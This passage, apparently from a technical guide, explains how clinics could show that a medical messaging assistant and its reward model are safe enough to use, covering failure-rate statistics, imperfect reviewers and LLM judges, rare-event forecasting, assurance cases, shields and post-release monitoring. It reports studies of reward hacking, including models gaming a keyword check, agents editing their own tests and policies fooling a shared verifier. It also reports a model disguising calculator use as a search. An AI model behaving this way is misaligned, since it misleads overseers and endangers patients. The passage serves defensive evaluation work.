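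Emergencies have to be tested separately. If the clinics allow one mishandled emergency in 1,000, they need to test 3,000 emergency messages without a failure. Only one message in 200 is an emergency, so a random sample would need 600,000 messages, or 600 days of traffic. Picking past emergencies out of the records would cut the reading to 100 hours, but the test would be valid only if the selection didn't favour obvious emergencies.

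Demonstrating the earlier requirement of fewer than one exploit per 160,000 drafts would take 480,000 clean drafts and 16,000 hours. Running the whole system on 30,000 messages and reading only the reply it would send to each would take much less time, but the result would apply only to that system, with 16 drafts per message and the same gate.

### Tests that do not match real use

The formula counts independent tests. Suppose the clinics reach 30,000 by writing 100 rewordings of each of 300 messages. If the results for rewordings of the same message have a correlation of ρ, the tests are worth roughly

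30,000 / (1 + 99ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, that is about 2,750 tests, which support a claim of only one in 920. If all 100 rewordings always give the same result, the clinics have 300 tests and can claim one in 100.

Testing different messages once each avoids this problem, but one safe reply is weak evidence that the same message will always get one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74%. Innocent rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so tidy test messages may give a very different failure rate from the messages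 patients type.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays users' past conversations through it to make its tests more realistic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the predicted rates of various kinds of misbehavior were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The error was much larger for one behavior, in which GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2.

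They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have corrected. The clinics' replay should therefore give the assistant the same tools and access to patient records that it will have in use.

The clinics also have to repeat the 30,000 tests whenever they change the policy. In the same study, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

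### Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that doctors notice every harmful reply. If they notice only a share s of them, the bound when they report none becomes 3/(s × n).

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts. Four drafts contained errors, and for each of these, 13 to 15 doctors failed to correct the error adequately. The share of errors caught, s, was therefore about 0.3. With reviewers like these, 30,000 tests with no failures found support a claimed failure rate of only one in 3,000, and a claim of one in 10,000 needs 100,000 such tests. Four errors are too few to estimate s for reviewers in general, and doctors whose only task is to look for harm would probably catch more.

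The clinics can measure s by mixing known harmful replies into the reviewers' work. If the reviewers catch all 60 planted replies, the same 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on their miss rate. This holds only if the planted replies are as hard to spot as the real harmful ones.

An automated reviewer can have an s of zero, in which case no number of clean tests gives a bound on the failure rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent, whose automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations. People found 23 distinct defects in those conversations. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, an LLM judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the developers had never connected its quality scores to the gate.

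False alarms cause a different problem when harm is rare. Let θ be the true rate of harmful replies, s the share of them that a judge flags, and c the share of harmless replies that it correctly passes. The share it flags is then

f = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)

Suppose θ is one in 10,000, s is 90% and c is 99%. Among 30,000 replies, the judge flags about 300 harmless ones and probably at least two of the three harmful ones. The flagged share is about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

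*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation for θ, a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

At such low rates, the correction needs an extremely accurate estimate of c. If the clinics estimated c at 99.1% instead of 99.0%, the corrected rate would be 12 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. At 98.9%, it would be negative. Weak judges make this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/(s + c − 1)², so it is nine times as large when s + c − 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

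Having doctors read the roughly 300 flagged replies is simpler. This takes about ten hours and removes the false alarms, but the doctors would still have to measure what the judge misses.

### Why search and sampling answer different questions

The trial optimisation may have found a message and reply that show a serious exploit. That proves the exploit exists, but the clinics can't tell from it how often, if ever, patients would encounter it. The number of exploits found depends on how long and how cleverly the testers searched, so dividing it by the number of attempts does not give the failure rate in use.

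Random samples have the opposite weakness, since they can miss exploits that are rare before training but much more common after it. In the earlier example, one draft in a million was an exploit before training, and training made exploits about 22,000 times as common. To stay below one in 160,000 after equally strong training, exploits would have to start below one in 3.5 billion. Showing this by sampling the untrained assistant would take more than ten billion drafts without an exploit. The clinics need to use the optimiser to bring out exploits, then test the trained assistant on random messages to measure how often it does harm.

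Importance sampling combines the two by searching for failures in a way that preserves their probabilities. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and gave each one the weight

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose 100 of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe version are harmful, and it was 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely writes some kind of harmful answer that the original does write.

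In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers for which the model's internal representations suggest that harm is more likely.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test can also help predict failures that did not occur during it. Suppose the assistant would answer one message harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and another once in a billion. A single reply to each will probably look safe, so these replies will not show that the first message is much riskier. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to predict how likely the worst message in a much larger set is to get a harmful answer.

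They convert each message's probability of a harmful reply, p, into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

ln S = aψ + b

where S is the share of messages with a score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one message in n should exceed, −(ln n + b)/a. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare extremes.

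If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of messages shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. On a line through these two points, each tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by two thirds.

| One message in | Chance of a harmful reply to it |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
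| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

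Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The clinics care about any harmful wording, so they would have to sample many replies to each message and have someone judge them. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated at most a thousandfold, and assumed that the test messages came from the same distribution as the real ones.

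*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

The method needs a straight tail and a test set that includes the riskiest kinds of message. Suppose one message in 5,000 comes from a patient with a recent organ transplant, and the assistant handles these messages badly. A test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a year's traffic contains about 73. The line fitted to the other patients' messages doesn't reflect the risk from these messages.

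Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But a forecast can also become accurate because the model gets worse. In another experiment, when they trained without a safeguard against this, the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

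### The limit of testing

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with far stricter limits on failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would fail once every ten billion hours on average, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

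Engineers could try to get around the limit in two ways. They can fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but for one experimental program, finding the last bug that mattered would have taken 340,000 years. They can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But to show that the failures are independent, engineers have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as much testing as checking the original claim directly. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

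The clinics' limit is loose enough to test. At 1,000 messages a day, it allows one harmful reply every ten days. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and a computer can replay messages far faster than patients send them. The constraint is then the time doctors need to read the replies. Testing a limit of one in a million would take them 100,000 hours at two minutes a reply.

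One response to the limit is to also count evidence from before the test. Suppose the clinics are 90% confident, based on the record of earlier versions, that the rate is one in 100,000, and the only alternative is a fault that does harm in one message in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, their confidence rises to 99.4% by Bayes' rule. If the alternative is instead a fault that does harm in one message in 5,000, the same tests raise their confidence to only 94%.

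*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to use such expert confidence cautiously. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of the probability falls on an assistant that always fails. The chance of harm on the next message could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Almost all of that comes from the expert's doubt, so claiming a lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce it. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to the highest levels.

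Another response is to add a safeguard and test the parts separately. The clinics could show with 3,000 clean tests that at most one winning draft in 1,000 is harmful, and with 30 harmful winning drafts, all caught, that the safeguard misses at most 10%. Multiplying these bounds gives a rate of at most one uncaught harmful draft in 10,000 for about a tenth of the reading, though with somewhat less than 95% confidence because both bounds have to hold. But if one winning draft in 1,000 is harmful, finding 30 of them takes about 30,000 messages, which eliminates the saving in reading. Planted drafts are quicker to obtain, but the safeguard may catch them more easily than harmful drafts that win the selection.

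A safeguard simple enough to check completely avoids this difficulty. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable system structure reduces the evidence needed. For example, the clinics could add a fixed rule that holds any reply approving two medicines on a list of dangerous combinations. If the assistant wrongly approves a listed pair in one relevant message in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the rule contains any fault, the chance of harm is at most one in 100,000. The multiplication is valid even if the rule and the assistant would fail on the same messages, because it assumes that a faulty rule never works. The 1% figure has to come from inspecting the rule or proving it correct, and the rule does not help a patient with chest pain or catch a combination missing from the list.

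## From test results to a decision to deploy

The clinics now have pair rankings, trial curves and bounds on failure rates, and someone must decide whether these results justify letting the assistant answer patients. An assurance argument sets out the reasoning for that decision so that a reviewer who wasn't involved in the testing can accept or reject it. It splits a top-level claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions the evidence depends on.

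Engineers in defence and aerospace often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with a box for each claim, piece of evidence and assumption. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) uses the notation to argue about civilian control of AI systems in government. It also lists defeaters, which are facts that would overturn a claim if true, such as an untested model update. The paper argues that a case without them is only "a justification document". Suppose the clinics claim that their gate catches 90% of harmful drafts. One defeater would be that the testers had measured this rate on ordinary drafts, not on drafts that had won the selection.

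Someone other than the developers should decide whether to accept the argument. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under current AI safety frameworks the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient. The clinics' doctors set the limits, which helps, but the clinics also need a reviewer with the power to refuse deployment.

### AMLAS-RL

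In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building assurance arguments about components that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Each of AMLAS-RL's six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If a requirement isn't met, the developers return to an earlier stage. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle.

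| Stage | Work | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Derive safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system | Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, collide in at most 10% |
| 2. Requirements | Put them in terms engineers can build and test | Flag unsafe zones and collisions as violations |
| 3. Data | Decide which situations training must cover, and write the test plans | Place all objects at random |
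| 4. Learning | Design the reward, train candidates and test them | Reward progress towards the goal, with penalties for violations |
| 5. Verification | Have an independent team test the chosen model | Add trials that start near the obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the full system and log its errors | Not reached |

The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the model, so they can't tune the model to it. In their own 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The independent team's random trials gave similar results. But in 250 trials that started near the obstacle, the success rate was 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones was 23.5 steps, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3.

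The vehicle's time in unsafe zones is a clearer failure than its success rate. The vehicle succeeded in 60.2% of 1,000 trials and 57.6% of 250, but neither result establishes whether it met the 60% requirement, because the margin of error is about three percentage points even with 1,000 trials. The 20-step limit also applies to each mission, but the teams compared it with an average, which can stay below 20 even if many missions exceed the limit.

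A reviewer should check the formulas as well as the results. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The formal check also swaps the codes for colliding and arriving, so as written it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The vehicle collided in fewer than 8% of missions, so these errors are probably in the paper and not in the software.

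AMLAS-RL requires developers to record the reward function in a log and to treat the reward as evidence of whether the model is learning, not of whether it is safe. Verification has to use other measures, preferably in scenarios that could expose reward hacking. After integration, the error log should cover sequences of actions, because some hacks only appear over many steps. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its cargo. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella had already argued in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) that assurance should explicitly test for the known weaknesses of reinforcement learning, including reward hacking.

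AMLAS-RL does not cover learned reward models. The vehicle's reward is a short formula that an engineer can check line by line, but a reward model has its own training data, labels and errors, which no stage of AMLAS-RL examines. The clinics could fill much of this gap by first putting the reward model through the original AMLAS, since a reward model, like the systems AMLAS covers, learns from labelled examples. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For the clinics, that would mean replies from their own assistant, labels that doctors have checked, enough emergencies, and examples of every kind of harm on the doctors' list.

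Because training changes the assistant's replies, the trial optimisation also has to be part of verifying the reward model.

### One reward model, three decisions

Suppose the clinics have gathered the following evidence. The figures are invented, but each comes from a test described earlier.

| | Training | Best of 16 | Release on the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training on up to one million scored replies makes no listed harm more common | At most one winning draft in 1,000 is harmful | At most one message in 10,000 leads to a harmful reply |
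| Evidence | In five trial runs, the earliest increase in any listed harm came at 1.4 million | Doctors read 3,000 winning drafts and found none harmful | The cut-off held 21 of 60 harmful winning drafts |
| Remaining doubt | Another run could go wrong sooner, and the list may omit some harms | The doctors may have missed something | The 60 drafts came from trial runs and may differ from those in use |
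| Decision | Accept, but stop at one million | Accept if later checks stop 90% of harmful drafts | Refuse |

The developers had planned to score two million replies, so the argument supports a changed version of their plan. Mahmoud and colleagues offer another signal for when to stop, which they calculate without a grader from the probabilities the policy assigns to text. In their experiments, it detected when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

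The third claim fails by a wide margin. If one winning draft in 1,000 is harmful and the cut-off misses 65% of these harmful drafts, about one message in 1,500 gets a harmful reply. Raising the cut-off would hold more harmful drafts, but the clinics have already set it as high as they can without holding more than 5% of good replies.

Three pairs of scores show how a reward model can be good at ranking replies but unfit to release them.

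| Message | Good reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen for a sore knee | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| A new rash | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Chest pain | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The model ranks every pair correctly, but any cut-off high enough to hold back the harmful ibuprofen reply also holds back two of the three good replies, the ones about the rash and the chest pain.

The clinics should keep the three decisions separate instead of giving the reward model one overall grade. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviews 373 studies, similarly recommends for language models that capability, robustness and governance be reported as separate layers of evidence, because a single safety score would hide the differences.

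### A separate evaluator

To release any replies automatically, the clinics need checks that the assistant has never been rewarded for passing. One option is a separate evaluator that the developers never use to train the assistant, choose drafts or compare versions. If it held back all 60 harmful winning drafts, its miss rate would be at most 5% by the 3/n rule. If at most one winning draft in 1,000 is harmful, at most one message in 20,000 would then lead to a harmful release, though confidence in this combined limit is somewhat below 95%.

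The evaluator must not share the reward model's errors. Suppose it misses 5% of ordinary harmful replies, but 40% of the harmful winners got their high scores from a bias that both models learned from the same public data. The evaluator would miss nearly all of those and 5% of the rest, or about 43% of the harmful winners. The clinics should build the evaluator from a different base model and train it on doctors' labels of harm, not on the preference data used to train the reward model.

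*SEEK-VAU* (2026) describes a system that explains unusual events in video and uses the same weights for its policy and verifier. The paper acknowledges that the policy could learn to produce evidence that satisfies the verifier without real support. To check for this, the researchers drew 100 cases from five bands of the verifier's score. Three people who could not see the scores rated the evidence, as did an outside model that had supplied none of the verifier's rewards. The clinics could also sample by score band, because a purely random sample might contain few of the confident approvals in which a shared error would do the most damage.

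In *ShallowDefend* (2026), researchers trained models to resist harmful requests, using either a "self-verified" reward or an external one, and compared them with other methods on five benchmarks. Five judges that were not used in training scored each benchmark. On one base model, the self-verified reward ranked first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark, while the external reward fell outside the top two in nine. A reward from outside the model is therefore not necessarily better. However, the five judges could still share a blind spot, and their agreement would not reveal it, as Afrin and Shihab proved for ensembles.

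### Rules that no score can override

A penalty lowers the reward for breaking a rule, but an agent can still gain by breaking it if the monitor often misses violations. Shielding instead removes the option to break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a shield that sits between the learning agent and its environment. The shield either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. It intervenes only when necessary, and it works both during training and in use.

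Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time. For example, the clinics could require

G(c → X a)

where c means that the patient has reported chest pain and a means that the assistant tells them to call an ambulance. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so a report of chest pain must always lead to that instruction in the next message. A program then builds the shield from the rule and a rough model of how the situation can change. The model is necessary because some violations become unavoidable long before they happen. A shield for a car heading towards a cliff, for instance, has to brake well before the edge. Most of the clinics' rules concern a single reply, so checking each draft before it goes out is enough.

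The shield is weakest where it has to translate ordinary language into symbols. A list of phrases could miss a patient who writes "my chest feels tight", and a learned classifier would bring back the errors the shield was meant to avoid. Rules are more reliable when the assistant acts through structured fields. If it can change a dose only through a form, a program can read the drug and the amount exactly and refuse any change a doctor hasn't approved.

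A rule should also test what a reply recommends, not how it sounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a clinical safety critic that uses fixed rules to score the recommendation itself, so adding a disclaimer doesn't raise the score. The guide's key measure is how often the critic approves a dangerous recommendation.

Developers should be wary of using simple rules as part of the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers rewarded answers about images for mentioning the right visual evidence, checked by keyword matching. The models could pass this check just by naming objects, and on safety questions, models of every size hacked the reward at least as often with it as without it.

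A shield also does not cover harms its rules omit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a shield can keep behavior within bounds but "does not certify an upstream learned model".

### People who review held replies

Holding a harmful draft protects the patient only if the nurse corrects it. In the simulation that Epocrates summarised, about two thirds of doctors failed to correct each faulty draft adequately. If nurses did no better, and the evaluator held 95% of harmful drafts, about 68% of harmful drafts would still reach patients. The evaluator would miss 5%, and the nurses would fail to correct about another 63%. One harmful winner in 1,000 would then become about one harmful reply in 1,500 messages.

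The nurse should therefore answer from the patient's message without seeing the draft. A limit of 5% means about 50 held replies a day. Answering them takes less than two hours at the 2.3 minutes per answer that Kummervold and Johnsen measured for doctors. Urgent messages have to go to the front of the queue, because a delayed reply about chest pain can harm the patient.

A reviewer could reasonably accept releasing routine messages automatically, given the separate evaluator, the fixed rules on doses and drug combinations, and the nurses who write their own replies. Replies about emergencies or doses should still go to a nurse until the clinics have tested those groups separately.

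### Changes after release

The argument covers one version of each component. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) audited a change to the scoring program behind a safety leaderboard for robots and recommends a "version card" that records the exact code, settings and random seeds. It also recommends logs detailed enough to rescore old runs without repeating them. If the clinics keep every draft, they can run a retrained reward model on last month's messages overnight and count how many selections and releases would change. But old drafts don't show what an assistant trained with the new model would write.

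The same paper suggests testing every new evaluator with a policy that does nothing. The clinics could score an empty reply, a copy of the patient's question and a polite line of thanks. If any of these outscores a good answer, the developers can reject the reward model before doctors spend time on it. The paper also warns that finding a defect in an old evaluator does not validate its replacement.

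| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained reward model | Fixed pairs, trial runs, winning drafts and gate |
| New or retrained policy | Trial runs, winning drafts and gate |
| New instructions, or more drafts per message | Winning drafts and gate |
| New evaluator or cut-off | Gate |

Some changes need testing even though they involve no new software. If a transplant clinic joins the group, the assistant will receive messages that the earlier tests barely covered. The clinics should run tests on such messages before the new clinic joins.

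Doctors also need to keep reading replies that have gone out. Suppose they check 100 random replies a day, which takes a little over three hours. If the rate of harmful replies rose to one in 1,000, ten times the limit, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 30 days. By then, about 30 patients would have received a harmful reply. Random samples are necessary for estimating the rate, but finding a problem this way is slow, so the doctors should also read complaints, replies with unusually high scores, and replies on which the reward model and the evaluator disagree.

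Before deployment, the clinics should decide what would make them withdraw the system. One rule would be to stop automatic release if the random sample contains two harmful replies in 30 days. If the true rate of harmful replies were exactly at the limit, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 4% of 30-day periods. At ten times the limit, it would stop the system in about 80% of them. After a single confirmed harm, all messages of that kind should go to nurses. Experienced staff should also be able to stop the system because something seems wrong. OpenAI's testers lacked this power when the flattering GPT-4o update went out.

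The clinics must have a practical way to withdraw the assistant. Answering all 1,000 messages by hand would take 38 hours of staff time a day, so they need either spare staff or a tested earlier version. An assistant trained with a faulty reward model keeps the habits it learned even after the reward model is removed. Those habits can also pass to later models through training data, as OpenAI found with its models' habit of mentioning goblins. The developers should restore a version from before the faulty training and remove the affected replies from their data.

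### What regulators ask

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not mention reward models. In practice, a reward model matters under Article 15 because it is part of how a developer makes the whole system robust and demonstrates that robustness.

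These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices. The clinics' assistant could fall under either date. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, and an assistant that its makers intend for diagnosis or treatment may be a medical device.

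Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A developer who retrains a reward model will need to ask whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The rules for medical devices may change again. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), which the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote before the regulation's adoption, explains that a separate European Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association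 MedTech Europe, supports handling the AI requirements through existing device assessments and says that the duties on robustness, human oversight and logging would remain.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers of AI devices can get planned updates approved in advance. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, though Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require one. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe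 Martens points out.

None of the plan's main elements is specific to reward models. If the assistant were a device, the clinics' supplier could propose a plan for retraining the reward model on new comparisons from doctors. The supplier could validate the retrained model with the retests in the table above, using failure limits set in advance.

### Can a learned reward support a safety claim?

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on a learned score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues for relying on one. Its method trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. After training the policy, it runs a safety test on held-out data and returns the policy only if the policy passes. The paper reports that the resulting policies satisfied the safety constraint with high probability. This view treats a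 learned score like any other measurement, with uncertainty that statistics can account for.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks learned verifiers below checks that run a program or a physical experiment. A learned verifier's soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed", and a policy can attack any single verifier. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make a task checkable by a program whenever they can, because flattery can't influence a program's result. It acknowledges that this is mostly impossible for open-ended helpfulness, which covers much of what patients ask.

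The disagreement is about whether a safety test needs only new messages or also a scorer other than the cost model used in training. New messages guard against a policy that does well only on familiar ones. But if the cost model also scores the final test, any reply that it wrongly scores as harmless will pass on new messages too. Suppose it gives no penalty for leaving out warnings about blood thinners. A test on 30,000 new messages would then put a tight bound on harm as the cost model scores it, but that bound would not cover the harm to patients who needed the warnings. If doctors scored the same test, the statistics would apply to harm as the doctors judge it.

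An independent check does not always add much. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an LLM judge was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking by coding agents, and that held-out test cases improved detection only slightly. This supports relying on a learned judge for obvious violations, such as an agent editing its own tests, but a missing caveat is much easier to overlook.

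Good ratings from a separate learned judge may not be enough to justify deploying a model with vulnerable users. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes an emotional-support model. An independent judge rated 97.8% of its replies 4 or higher and none 2 or lower, but the paper still calls for broader risk detection and human oversight before anyone deploys the model with vulnerable people.

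The critics have the better argument about releasing medical advice, where errors are serious and the score has been a target of optimisation. But they can't assume that a human check is independent of the reward model. The raters behind one reward model gave hedged answers lower marks, and the model learned to do the same. Doctors who also prefer confident answers would approve overconfident replies, so the clinics should also compare the assistant's advice with what later happened to the patients.
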